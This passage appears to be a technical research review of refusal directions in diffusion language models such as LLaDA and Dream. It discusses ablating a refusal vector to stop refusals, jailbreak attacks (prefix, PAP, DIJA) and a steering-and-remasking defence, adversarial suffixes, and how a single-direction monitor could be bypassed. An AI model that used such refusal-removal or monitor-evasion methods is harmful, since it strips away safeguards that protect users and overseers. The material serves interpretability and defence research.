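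### DiffusionGemma and components across steps

The commitment explanation applies less directly to DiffusionGemma. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that this model starts with random tokens instead of masks. At each step it keeps the predictions made with fairly high confidence and replaces the others with new random tokens, and any token can still change later. In one example, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. Its most likely answer was 9 at first, but it corrected this to 8 after generating the reasoning later in the text.

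Late ablation might therefore do more in DiffusionGemma than in LLaDA. But the study found cases of "lock-in", where an early answer and the words around it became hard to change. Response length can also settle almost immediately. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted padding beyond about position 55 after one step, and the finished response had 50 tokens. Early steps could therefore have the most influence even if later steps can still revise tokens.

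Applying the four schedules to DiffusionGemma would take some care because the model processes the prompt once, before denoising starts, and reuses the stored result for the whole stretch of text. An ablation that began with the denoising steps would miss the prompt, where ablation had most of its effect in LLaDA. One solution is to store two versions of the processed prompt, one ablated and one untouched, and switch between them from step to step.

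The study suggests future work on activation patching across steps, in which an activation is copied from one denoising step into another to observe what changes. It also suggests investigating whether some components specialise in early steps and others in late ones, which it describes as plausible but did not test.

A single refusal direction could still exist despite such specialisation. One set of attention heads might write the refusal signal at step 2 and another at step 40, both along the same vector. It is also possible that the same heads write along different vectors as the response fills up.

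### One vector that works, or one representation that lasts

Shnaidman and colleagues showed that ablating one fixed vector throughout generation stops LLaDA from refusing. Nobody has shown that LLaDA also represents the contrast between harmful and harmless requests along the same direction at every denoising step. The ablation schedules make this harder to infer from the main result. Late ablation has little effect, so a vector that fitted only the early steps would have stopped refusals nearly as well.

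A fixed vector can also work without fitting exactly. Let v_t be the true direction at step t, and suppose an activation has a component c along it. Removing v leaves

c (1 − cos²θ)

along v_t, where θ is the angle between v and v_t. If the cosine is 0.9, ablation leaves 19% of the signal. If it is 0.5, it leaves 75%. The direction could therefore rotate by a fair amount, about 26 degrees in the first case, before ablation lost much of its effect.

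*Steering Without Breaking* notes that activations in diffusion models shift with the masking ratio, but this doesn't mean that the refusal direction rotates. If the same shift s_t applies to harmful and harmless prompts, it cancels in the difference in means:

(μ_harmful + s_t) − (μ_harmless + s_t) = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The direction can change only if the shift differs between harmful and harmless requests. Rahimi and colleagues computed separate averages for harmful and harmless prompts at each of 32 steps, which is part of what is needed to look for such a change, but they did not compare the differences between those averages across steps. Their averages also come from generated tokens. By the later steps, the harmful prompts have mostly led to refusals and the harmless ones to answers, so a change in direction there could reflect only the different words in the responses.

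A better test would extract a direction at each step while controlling for the response:

1. Choose several masking ratios and prepare partly written responses for each. Pair every harmful and every harmless prompt with the same responses, including some refusals, some compliant openings and some neutral text.
2. At each ratio, compute the difference in means at the layer and template token that gave the original vector.
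3. Compare the resulting directions by their cosines. To see how much disagreement is just noise, split the prompts in half and compare two estimates from the same ratio.
4. Ablate each direction at each ratio, including ratios other than its own, and measure the change in the probability of refusal words at the remaining masks.

High cosines between vectors from different mask ratios, close to those between vectors from the two halves of the data, would support a lasting representation. If the cosines fell but ablating the early vector still worked at late ratios, the representation would have changed without making the ablation ineffective. The early vector's effect at late ratios has to be measured from predictions at the masked positions, because finished responses also contain tokens committed before the ablation, such as an "I'm sorry" that no vector can remove.

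## Whether adding a direction produces refusal

Ablating the refusal direction stops most of LLaDA's refusals, so those refusals depend on it, but this doesn't show that the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Testing that would mean adding the direction while the model answers harmless requests and seeing whether the model starts to refuse. When Arditi and colleagues did this with autoregressive models, the models began refusing harmless instructions. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a masked diffusion model.

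Shnaidman and colleagues tested only whether removing the direction reduces refusal, and all their test prompts are harmful, although they describe steering as a way to control refusal. The first version of their paper gives ablation as its only update rule. It includes an example of output in French, but no figures for output language or any other attribute besides refusal and safety.

### A defence that adds a vector

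*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (May 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It describes a jailbreak defence for LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream that adds a vector pointing towards refusals. The defence uses two directions built from WildJailbreak, a large set of harmful and benign prompts with responses.

The gating direction measures how harmful the current state looks. To find it, the team put a fully masked response after each harmful or benign prompt, averaged the activations over the masked positions, and took the difference in means:

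v_gate = normalise(harmful mean − benign mean)

The steering direction determines which way to push. Here the prompt stays the same and the response varies. The team took a safe refusal and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, masked the same randomly chosen positions in both, and averaged the activations at those positions. At masking ratio ρ, the direction is

d_ρ = normalise(mean of [safe − unsafe])

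The team computed d_ρ at masking ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, then averaged the four vectors and rescaled the result to length one to get v_steer.

Both sides of this contrast use the same request, so it targets refusal more directly than a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. But the direction may partly encode the kind of text around a masked position rather than a decision to refuse. At a masking ratio of 0.3, 70% of the response is visible, so the masked positions sit inside either a mostly written refusal or a mostly written harmful answer.

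At each denoising step, the defence does the following:

1. It averages the activations of the response tokens committed so far. At the first step there are none, so it uses the masked positions. The component of this average along v_gate is the score s_t.
2. It converts the score into a strength between 0 and 1, g_t = clip((s_t − τ)/δ, 0, 1), where τ is a threshold and δ sets how gradually the gate opens.
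3. At one later layer, it changes the activation at every masked position to h′ = h + g_t α c v_steer, where c is a scale factor for that layer and α is 1.

For LLaDA, τ is 7. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would give no push, 8 would give half strength, and 9 or more would give full strength. LLaDA's gate reads layer 18 and the push happens at layer 25, so both fit into one forward pass. (The settings listed for Dream put the gate at layer 17 and the push at layer 14, which doesn't fit that description.)

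The push may be poorly suited to the earliest steps, where ablation had its largest effect. The team generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, about one per step, so more than 80% of the response is still masked during the first 26 steps. None of the four masking ratios is that high. The gate may also be partly closed during these steps, because the team found that the harmful signal in LLaDA's first block starts weak and grows during denoising.

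The other half of the defence is remasking. After the first generation block, a small classifier estimates from the activations whether the response is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold (0.12 for LLaDA), the sampler replaces the whole block and 80% of the prompt with masks. The model then fills in these positions again with steering on, so it can change tokens that ordinary sampling would have left fixed.

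### How well the defence works

The team tested three attacks. The prefix attack puts a long instruction before the request, telling the model to behave as an unrestricted chatbot. PAP rewrites the request so that an expert seems to endorse it. DIJA mixes masks into the prompt for the model to fill in. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on JailbreakBench requests, averaged over two judges (Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b) and three runs.

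| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA, defended | LLaDA-1.5 | LLaDA-1.5, defended | Dream | Dream, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 32.7 | 0.7 | 41.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PAP | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| DIJA | 85.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 36.0 |

The defence nearly eliminated the prefix attack on both LLaDA models. On two other sets of harmful requests, it roughly halved LLaDA's average over the three attacks. With HarmBench requests the average was 50.4% without the defence and 24.9% with it, and with StrongReject requests it was 47.5% without and 25.6% with.

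Dream benefited much less from the defence. Its average attack success rates on the three sets fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and a written reminder to act responsibly worked better on all three. The judges' results for Dream also differed sharply. Without the defence, Llama Guard 4 classified 64.3% of DIJA attacks on JailbreakBench as successful, while gpt-oss classified 7.3% as successful. With the defence, the rate fell to 60.7% under Llama Guard 4 but rose to 11.3% under gpt-oss.

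### How much of this is steering?

The team switched off parts of the defence in one setting, DIJA attacks on LLaDA with JailbreakBench requests. One variant had no detector. The detector triggers the remasking, so this variant presumably had steering alone. Together with the undefended model, that gives all four combinations:

| | No remasking | Remasking |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.5% | 73.5% |
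| Steering | 84.0% | 63.4% |

Steering lowered the success rate by 1.5 points on its own and by 10.1 points when added to remasking. Remasking had a larger effect, lowering it by 12 points on its own and by 20.6 points when added to steering. This is probably because the harmful text that DIJA places around the masks keeps biasing the masked positions towards compliance until remasking removes that text.

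Most of the benefit of remasking depended on hiding the prompt. When the team left the prompt intact but kept the other parts of the defence, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

There is no similar breakdown for the prefix attack, where the defence had its greatest success. Steering could have contributed much more there.

### Refusals or just safer text?

The attack results measure how often a response was harmful, not how often the model refused. A response could be safe because LLaDA refused the request, or because it had lost the information about what was requested. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* gives no refusal rate for harmful requests, so the results can't distinguish these cases.

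Another experiment suggests that lost information is a large part of the effect. When the team increased the share of the prompt that the sampler hides from 60% to 100%, the success rate of DIJA fell from 77.9% to 26.5%. With the whole prompt hidden, the model has no request left to refuse, although steering could still push it to write a stock refusal. (The paper says this experiment used Dream, but the accompanying refusal rates on harmless prompts are closer to those it reports for LLaDA.)

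The team measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 11.5% to 13.8% for LLaDA and from 12% to 15% for LLaDA-1.5, but fell from 32.9% to 23.7% for Dream.

The gate is supposed to stay closed on harmless prompts, so this is a weak test of whether adding the direction produces refusal. A small rise in refusals could mean that v_steer doesn't cause them, or that the defence rarely added it. Dream's result is odd for a method that pushes towards refusal. Remasking may have hidden the alarming words that would have triggered refusals in some questions, but the paper doesn't test this.

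The defense affected ordinary tasks unevenly. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, stayed within 0.6 points of the undefended score for all three models. On GSM8K, which has easier arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.0% for LLaDA, from 82.5% to 78.5% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 33.9% to 31.7% for Dream. Evidently the gate or the detector responds to some harmless arithmetic problems, but the results don't show which of the two does.

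The team classified at most 1.3% of the defended LLaDA's responses under attack as empty, repetitive or garbled.

### Four directions and their average

The team extracted a steering direction at each of four masking ratios. Comparing these directions would help show whether the direction stays the same as the response fills up, but the team reports only their average.

The length of the average would be informative. If the average cosine between pairs of the four unit vectors is m, their mean has length

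√((1 + 3m)/4)

The average of four unit-length directions has length 1 if they are identical, 0.79 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.5, and 0.5 if they are mutually perpendicular. Rescaling the average to length 1 discards this information, although rescaling requires computing the original length. An original length near 1 would be evidence that the contrast between refusing and complying keeps its direction from 30% to 80% masking.

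### Adding concepts at every step

Adding a direction works in masked diffusion models for purposes other than refusal. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA and added individual features to the residual stream at one layer. They did this at each of 30 denoising steps while the model continued a neutral opening such as "Findings show that". They added the feature at all positions in Dream, but only at masked positions in LLaDA.

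The team scored how strongly the feature's concept appeared in the continuation, scaling the gain so that its maximum is typically 1. It also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. At layer 23, the best features for Dream raised the concept score by 0.35 and perplexity by 35%. At the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model that Dream started from, the increases were 0.28 and 43%. At layer 27, the concept score rose by 0.33 for Dream and only 0.03 for Qwen. LLaDA's largest gain in concept score was 0.25, at layer 26, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3 8B at the same depth.

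These results don't show whether it is better to steer all positions or only the masked ones, because each model got a different treatment. Wang and colleagues varied the positions within Dream, but they show only example outputs. Adding an audio feature at five positions produced a sentence about adjusting the volume, and adding it at 15 produced a sentence full of references to channels, speakers and surround sound.

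The examples with different numbers of steps are more surprising. The team added a feature for limits and bounds at the same strength over 10, 30 and 50 steps. The 10-step output repeated upper and lower limits over and over, while the 50-step output mentioned one limit briefly. If repeated additions simply accumulated, the effect should have been strongest at 50 steps.

One explanation is that Dream has to commit about three tokens at once when it generates 30 tokens in 10 steps. Several positions may then be filled with words for the same concept, because tokens committed in the same step don't depend on each other. With more steps, each new word can depend on the previous ones. One example at each setting can't establish this explanation, but the examples do show that the number of steps isn't a reliable measure of the dose.

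The paper reports no test of a refusal feature, and inducing refusal may be harder than adding a topic. The prompt "Findings show that" can be continued with almost any topic, so the added vector has little to override. A harmless request already leads the model toward a particular answer, which the vector would have to override to produce a refusal.

### Steering towards a reference text

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, don't use a fixed vector. They give the model a reference text with the desired quality, such as a glowing review. At each denoising step they mask the reference to the same degree as the text the model is writing, run the model on both, and move one set of activations towards the other:

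h′ = h + α [A(h_reference) − A(h)]

Here A averages the activations over a window of neighbouring tokens, six by default. This blurs out individual words and is meant to preserve the general meaning.

The update depends on the position, the denoising step and the text so far, and it shrinks as the two texts become more alike. If their averaged activations differ by 10 and α is 0.8, one update reduces the difference by about 8, leaving 2. A second would reduce it by only 1.6. A fixed vector would move the activations by 8 both times and overshoot on the second.

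On the base version of LLaDA, which has no chat training, this method made 100% of continuations positive and 71.2% toxic, according to separate classifiers. The best comparison method reached 69.4% and 9.0%. The steered text rarely copied four words in a row from the reference, but it could reuse much of the reference's vocabulary. In one example, the reference called someone incompetent, clumsy and a burden, and the output repeated all three descriptions.

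Avrahami and Nachmani tested only sentiment and toxicity. Their results show that changing LLaDA's activations can give its text a quality it would otherwise rarely have. They don't show that one direction is enough, because the difference between two sets of activations can lie along many directions at once. Using a refusal as the reference text might well make a chat model refuse harmless requests, but this would show only that some combination of changes can cause refusal.

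### The problem of dose

Adding a direction v requires choosing a strength α, and each repetition adds another αv. Ablation has no strength setting, and repeating it changes nothing once the component along v is gone. Adding αv at each of LLaDA's 32 layers would add 32αv in a single forward pass, not counting any effect of the additions on later layers' outputs.

LLaDA's standard sampler recomputes every activation at each denoising step, so a vector added at step 5 is gone at step 6. If the vector is added to the prompt's activations at one layer in every step, those activations include it only once at each step, and the additions don't accumulate over the 64 steps.

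The effect can still accumulate through the text. Suppose the vector makes LLaDA commit "I'm sorry" in the first few steps. Those words already favour a refusal, and each later step adds the vector again at full strength, so the output could become a string of apologies. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) describes a similar effect for a method that directly raises the scores of chosen words. The method applies the same bias at every step, so small preferences can add up over the finished text.

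*Steering Without Breaking* gives a simple model of how to spread a dose over the steps. Let α_t be the strength at step t. For small additions, the useful effect at that step is roughly s_t α_t, and the damage is roughly ½ c_t α_t², where s_t and c_t describe how sensitive the step is. Damage grows with the square of the strength, so the schedule that achieves a given total effect with the least damage has

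α_t proportional to s_t / c_t

Suppose eight steps have equal c_t, and the first is eight times as responsive as each of the others. The best schedule then uses 1.69 times the strength of a constant schedule at the first step and 0.21 times at the rest. It achieves the same effect with 40% of the damage.

Ablating the refusal direction worked best in the early steps, so adding it in those steps is the obvious schedule to try. But inducing a refusal may require an addition too large for this model, which applies only to small ones. The addition may also have little effect until it is large enough to change the opening words of the response.

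If adding the direction at only one strength fails to produce refusal, the result is hard to interpret. The strength may have been too low to change the answer, even if the direction can cause refusal, or so high that the answer became nonsense, which is neither compliance nor refusal.

### The missing experiment

LLaDA is the best model to start with, since it has a working refusal vector and rarely fails to refuse when it should. A first version of the experiment could look like this:

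1. Take 100 ordinary harmless requests that played no part in computing the vector, and record how often LLaDA refuses them without intervention.
2. Add v at layer 23, where it came from, at strengths of ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 times the original difference in means. A strength of 1 moves the average harmless activation at the source position to the harmful average.
3. Add it at the prompt positions, at the masked response positions, or at both. The ablation results suggest that the prompt positions should work best.
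4. Compare four schedules: every step, the first step only, the first quarter of each block and the last quarter of each block.
5. Repeat the runs with at least ten random vectors of the same length, and with a difference in means between two harmless topics.

Llama Guard's safety rate can't show whether adding the direction produces refusal, because a normal answer to a harmless request is already safe. The experiment needs both the keyword refusal rate and a judge that distinguishes refusals, real answers and nonsense. It should also record perplexity and repetition, since an output that repeats "I cannot" 20 times counts as a keyword refusal but may not be a real one.

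The clearest positive result would be coherent refusals of most harmless requests at a strength near 1, with almost none from the control vectors. If refusals appeared only at a strength of 4, the direction would still cause refusal, but perhaps only by pushing the activations well beyond their usual range. If the text became incoherent before any refusals appeared, that would be evidence that the direction isn't sufficient at that layer and those positions, though it might still work at others.

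The experiment needn't take much compute. Testing 12 vectors at five strengths on 100 requests, with one choice of positions and one schedule, would produce 6,000 responses. At 64 steps each, that is 384,000 forward passes, about a sixth more than selecting a vector from 160 candidates would take. The most promising strengths could then be tested with the other positions and schedules.

An even simpler test could run the defence in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* on harmless requests, with its gate fixed at g_t = 1 and its detector switched off so that nothing is remasked. The model would then receive v_steer at full strength at every step with the prompt intact, so any new refusals would have to come from the added vector.

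## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Even if adding the refusal direction made LLaDA refuse harmless requests, other vectors might do the same. Shnaidman and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that an "approximately one-dimensional" subspace governs refusal in several masked diffusion models. Arditi and colleagues similarly describe a one-dimensional subspace as mediating refusal in autoregressive models. But every ablation of refusal that Shnaidman and colleagues describe removes one vector at any given layer, and nobody appears to have published a test that removes several from a diffusion model. Removing one dimension stopped most refusals, but that doesn't show that refusal occupies only one dimension.

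### How several directions can look like one

Suppose a model represents two features of a request, x and y, along perpendicular directions, and refuses whenever x + y is at least 5. Harmful requests are at (4, 4) and harmless ones at (0, 0).

Ablating the x direction moves a harmful request to (0, 4). The sum is now 4, so the model complies. Ablating y works equally well. Ablating the difference in means, (4, 4), leaves (0, 0). Ablating any direction between the x and y axes leaves a sum of at most 4, and adding a vector of length 5 along any of these directions makes the model refuse a harmless request.

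In this model, infinitely many directions control refusal, including two perpendicular ones, but the decision depends only on x + y. Refusal is therefore one-dimensional if we count the quantities the decision depends on, but not if we count the features that contribute to it.

If the model instead refuses when either feature reaches 4, the features are two separate triggers, and ablating x alone no longer stops refusals. Ablating the difference in means still does, because both features rise together on the harmful requests and the ablation removes both. Only requests where the features differ reveal that the vector combines them. For a request at (10, 0), ablating the difference in means leaves (5, −5), and the model still refuses because the first feature is above 4.

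A cheap first check would be to break LLaDA's results down by type of request. JailbreakBench has ten categories, from malware to disinformation, and a vector that mixes several features might work much better on some than on others. (With 100 requests in total, only a large difference would show.)

Another check, which needs no new responses, is to compute the cosine between two vectors that Shnaidman and colleagues already have. Each vector stops LLaDA's refusals; one comes from before the instruction and the other from after it. The main text of their paper doesn't include this cosine. A value near 1 would mean that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, while a low value would make them more like x and y in the toy model.

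### Why repeating the method finds nothing

It might seem natural to remove the first direction from the stored activations and run the difference in means again. This can't work. With r as the original difference and v as the unit vector along it, the new difference is

r′ = r − (v·r) v = r − ‖r‖ v = 0

After ablation, the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts is zero however many directions refusal has. Training a linear classifier on the ablated activations also does little to show whether there is one direction or several. Its average score is the same for both sets, and under a convex loss such as log loss, any spread around that average increases the loss, so the best linear classifier gives every prompt the same score.

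There are still two ways to find a new vector. One is to take the difference in means at another layer or token position, where it usually isn't parallel to v, so part of it remains after the projection. The other is to rerun the model with v ablated, which changes the inputs to every later computation and may produce a new contrast. In either case, the new vector must still pass its own ablation test.

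Iterative nullspace projection finds several directions by training a linear classifier to separate activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones, removing the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeating on what remains. The procedure can continue because a classifier's weights needn't line up with the difference in means. For example, if the average activations are (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones, they differ by (3, 4). If the second coordinate is very noisy, the classifier may rely almost entirely on the first. Removing the first coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 4) for the next classifier to find. The procedure then finds two directions in the same data that gives one difference in means, so the number it finds doesn't measure how many directions refusal has.

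In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) compared the two approaches on five open chat models. They used the classifier directions in two ways: nullspace projection, which sets the activations' components along those directions to zero, and counterfactual flipping, which pushes activations across the classifier's boundary. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ordinary ablation did. Nullspace projection was consistently weaker and left activations between the harmful and harmless clusters instead of inside the harmless one. Flipping only the leading directions kept most of the effect, and perplexity stayed near its normal level.

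Removing several of the directions that classifiers find worked no better than removing one, as it should have if refusal simply consisted of those directions. This may be because the directions that best separate the prompts aren't the ones that do most to cause refusal. The comparison is not evidence that suppressing refusal requires several directions.

### Searching for directions that work

A more direct approach is to search for vectors by their effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it barely changed answers to harmless requests.

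In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating these vectors was about as effective as ablating the difference in means, and it did less damage. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means ablated and 56.7 with the new vector ablated. The difference in means is therefore not the only vector that works.

The team then searched for cones of refusal directions. Each cone is the set of all non-negative linear combinations of several perpendicular vectors, and every direction in it should control refusal. The team tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all tested models, although the least effective directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

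A model with a cone of refusal directions may still have only one refusal mechanism. The toy model that refuses when x + y reaches 5 has a two-dimensional cone, but its refusal depends only on that sum. Perpendicular directions can also interact. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers because the layers in between mix them.

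So they imposed a stricter condition, under which ablating one direction must not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer examined. Several directions approximately met this condition and still worked better than random ones, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together kept raising the attack success rate, and ablating four raised it above the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

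The model's input can also change its activations along these directions. The team optimised adversarial suffixes (strings of text appended to a request) to suppress the first independent direction, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, about the same rate as when they ablated that direction directly.

This is good evidence that several directions contribute separately to refusal in autoregressive models, but weaker evidence that there are separate decisions. If a harmful request sits at (6, 6) in the toy model, ablating x or y alone leaves a sum of 6, which is still a refusal, while ablating both leaves 0. A single decision that adds up several inputs would therefore also produce gains from combining directions. The team also trained every direction towards the same target responses, which it had produced with the difference-in-means vector, and acknowledges that sharing targets may have limited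 how distinct the directions could be.

Removing several directions can suppress refusal much more than removing one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating the difference in means on Qwen2.5 7B gave an attack success rate of 65%. The paper's own method reached 77% with one direction, 75% with three and 96% with five. The cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues rose from 67% with one direction to 72% with three, then stopped improving.

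Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged, which rules out general damage to the model as the explanation for such gains in larger models. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, random ablation raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, so some of the gains on small models may come from general damage.

Another way to get several directions is to take several local averages of the harmful prompts and subtract the harmless average from each. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* does this with self-organising maps, a clustering method, and proves that the difference in means is a special case of this method. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that ablating several of these directions worked better than ablating one.

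The gradient search would need only a small change to work on LLaDA. Backpropagating through 64 denoising steps would take a lot of compute, but the search could use LLaDA's training objective instead. It would mask part of a target response and measure how well the model predicts the masked tokens while the vector is ablated or added. Each measurement takes one forward pass, and using several masking ratios would cover different stages of denoising.

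### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse requests that aren't harmful, for example because a question is incomplete, because they can't process an image, or because they have no body and so no favourite food. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate direction for each of 11 such categories, including several kinds of harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

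Adding the different directions had similar effects, however. The test set had 100 prompts that call for refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each set. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 85% of both sets. The style of the responses differed. The direction for questions about the model's own life produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

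These figures alone are weak evidence of a shared control, because directions can't differ much in effect when they make a model refuse nearly everything. The team does report a similar pattern at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. It barely changed Qwen's refusal rates, which ended at 50% for prompts that call for refusal and 47% for harmless ones.

Ablation showed the differences between the directions more clearly. The team took prompts each model had refused, drawn from all the categories, and counted how many the model stopped refusing after ablation.

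| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime prompts | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Qwen, two other single-category directions worked on most of the prompts (59.5% and 73.5%). In Llama and Gemma none did, but a single vector computed from a mixture of categories worked on most of them in all three models. That is how a vector that combines several features would behave. (The paper also says that ablating the safety direction makes refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with 1.8% for Gemma unless the two tests used different settings.)

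A sparse autoencoder analysis of Gemma and Llama supports the same interpretation. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to particular topics or styles. The 11 directions may therefore be different weighted combinations of overlapping features, which would explain why they all cause refusals even though they point different ways.

Shnaidman and colleagues computed LLaDA's vector by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and tested it only on harmful prompts. Even a perfect result would therefore apply only to how LLaDA refuses harmful requests, and not to how it responds to incomplete questions or questions it can't answer. Researchers would need only new prompts to extract a direction from each of those other categories and ablate it on all the rest.

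### Harmfulness and refusal

The prompts leave another ambiguity, because the vector contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it would nearly always answer. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector H to the activation and an upcoming refusal adds a vector R. The average activation, relative to a harmless prompt that the model answers, is then:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
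|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | H + R | H |
| Harmless prompt | R | 0 |

The method subtracts the bottom-right cell from the top-left one and gets H + R. Discarding the harmful prompts that the model answered ensures that the average fully includes refusal, but it also makes harmfulness and refusal coincide perfectly in the remaining prompts. This filter would matter most for MMaDA, which refuses only about a quarter of plainly harmful requests. Without the filter, the difference for MMaDA would have been roughly H + R/4, which is mostly harmfulness.

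Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two concepts in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, the models' representations of the answered harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests, and their representations of the refused harmless requests resembled those of other harmless ones. At the last template token, the answered harmful requests instead resembled other answered requests, and the refused harmless requests resembled other refused ones. So the models seem to represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the end of the template.

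Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

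A low cosine could just reflect the different token positions, so the team devised a test in which harmfulness and refusal call for opposite replies. They appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now treated the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which couldn't happen if the two were a single direction.

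If harmfulness leads to refusal, removing either one might stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The successful ablation in LLaDA therefore doesn't show whether the vector represents harmfulness, refusal or both. The steering paper calls the vector a refusal direction throughout its main text, but its conclusion suggests that the signal captures "language-agnostic representations of harmful intent".

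Better-matched prompts wouldn't resolve this. The post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* describes 1,000 pairs that differ as little as possible except in intent, such as how to trigger an allergic reaction through a meal and how to cook safely for someone with allergies. Matching removes differences in topic and wording from the vector. But if the model refuses the harmful prompt in each pair and answers the other, the difference is still H + R.

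Separating the concepts by token position could also be harder in LLaDA. Its attention lets a refusal signal that forms at the final template tokens reach the instruction, which causal attention prevents. A partly written refusal can also influence both positions, so both might carry both concepts. The architecture doesn't force the concepts to stay apart, but training might still separate them, since the effective vectors in LLaDA cluster at a few tokens.

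Separating H and R by type of prompt would be safer, with both computed from the cells of the table at every position. LLaDA refuses some harmless questions in XSTest, which could supply the bottom-left cell. It rarely answers plainly harmful requests, so MMaDA would be a better source for the top-right one. It would also be easy to ask a masked diffusion model the question about harm by giving it a response consisting of a single mask, adding H or R to the prompt, and comparing the probabilities of "Certainly" and "No". The main text of Shnaidman and colleagues' paper includes no comparable test. The defence in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* uses separate gating and steering directions for LLaDA, but that doesn't show that the model itself distinguishes the concepts.

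### When one direction is enough

The number of directions may matter little to someone who only wants to switch refusal off. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a review of the dispute, notes that even if refusal is represented in several dimensions, disabling it does not necessarily require removing several directions. Each additional direction removed also takes away some of the model's capacity. The review cites a study of Llama-3 8B in which one dominant direction controlled refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as one for role-play, only modulated it. In LLaDA, ablating a single vector produced harmful responses to 84 of 100 requests, so removing more directions could add at most 16.

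The number of directions matters more to a defender, because a monitor that measures only the component along v might miss an attack that works through another direction. Wollschläger and colleagues showed with optimised suffixes that such attacks are possible in an autoregressive model.

The number of refusal directions may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training on more varied refusal openings can raise the stable rank of refusal activations and weaken ablation attacks. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it measures how evenly the matrix spreads over its dimensions. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, close to one dimension, while 5, 5 and 5 give 3. A model's refusals might look one-dimensional only because it learned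 to open every one with "I'm sorry".

Model families differ too. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) isolates the change that alignment training makes to activations on harmful prompts beyond the change it makes on harmless ones, then compares the main direction of this extra change with the usual refusal direction. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.86 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.77 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.50 for Qwen2.5 7B. Dream, which started from Qwen2.5, might therefore depend on more directions than LLaDA for reasons unrelated to diffusion.

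### Looking for a second direction in LLaDA

To test for other refusal directions, researchers could start with the candidate vectors that Shnaidman and colleagues computed at other layers and template tokens. They would subtract from each candidate its component along the selected vector v, rescale the remainder to length one, and ablate it alone. Refusals then have far more room to fall than if the remainder were ablated together with v, because the unmodified LLaDA refuses nearly every harmful request.

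If ablating each remainder failed to reduce refusals, that would support the claim of a one-dimensional subspace. If ablating one did reduce refusals, the next step would be to measure the component along v in later layers during that ablation. A drop would suggest that the remainder acts through v, and no drop would suggest a separate route to refusal. The test would miss features that always rise together on the chosen prompts, like the two triggers in the toy model, so the prompts should include requests that LLaDA refuses for different reasons.

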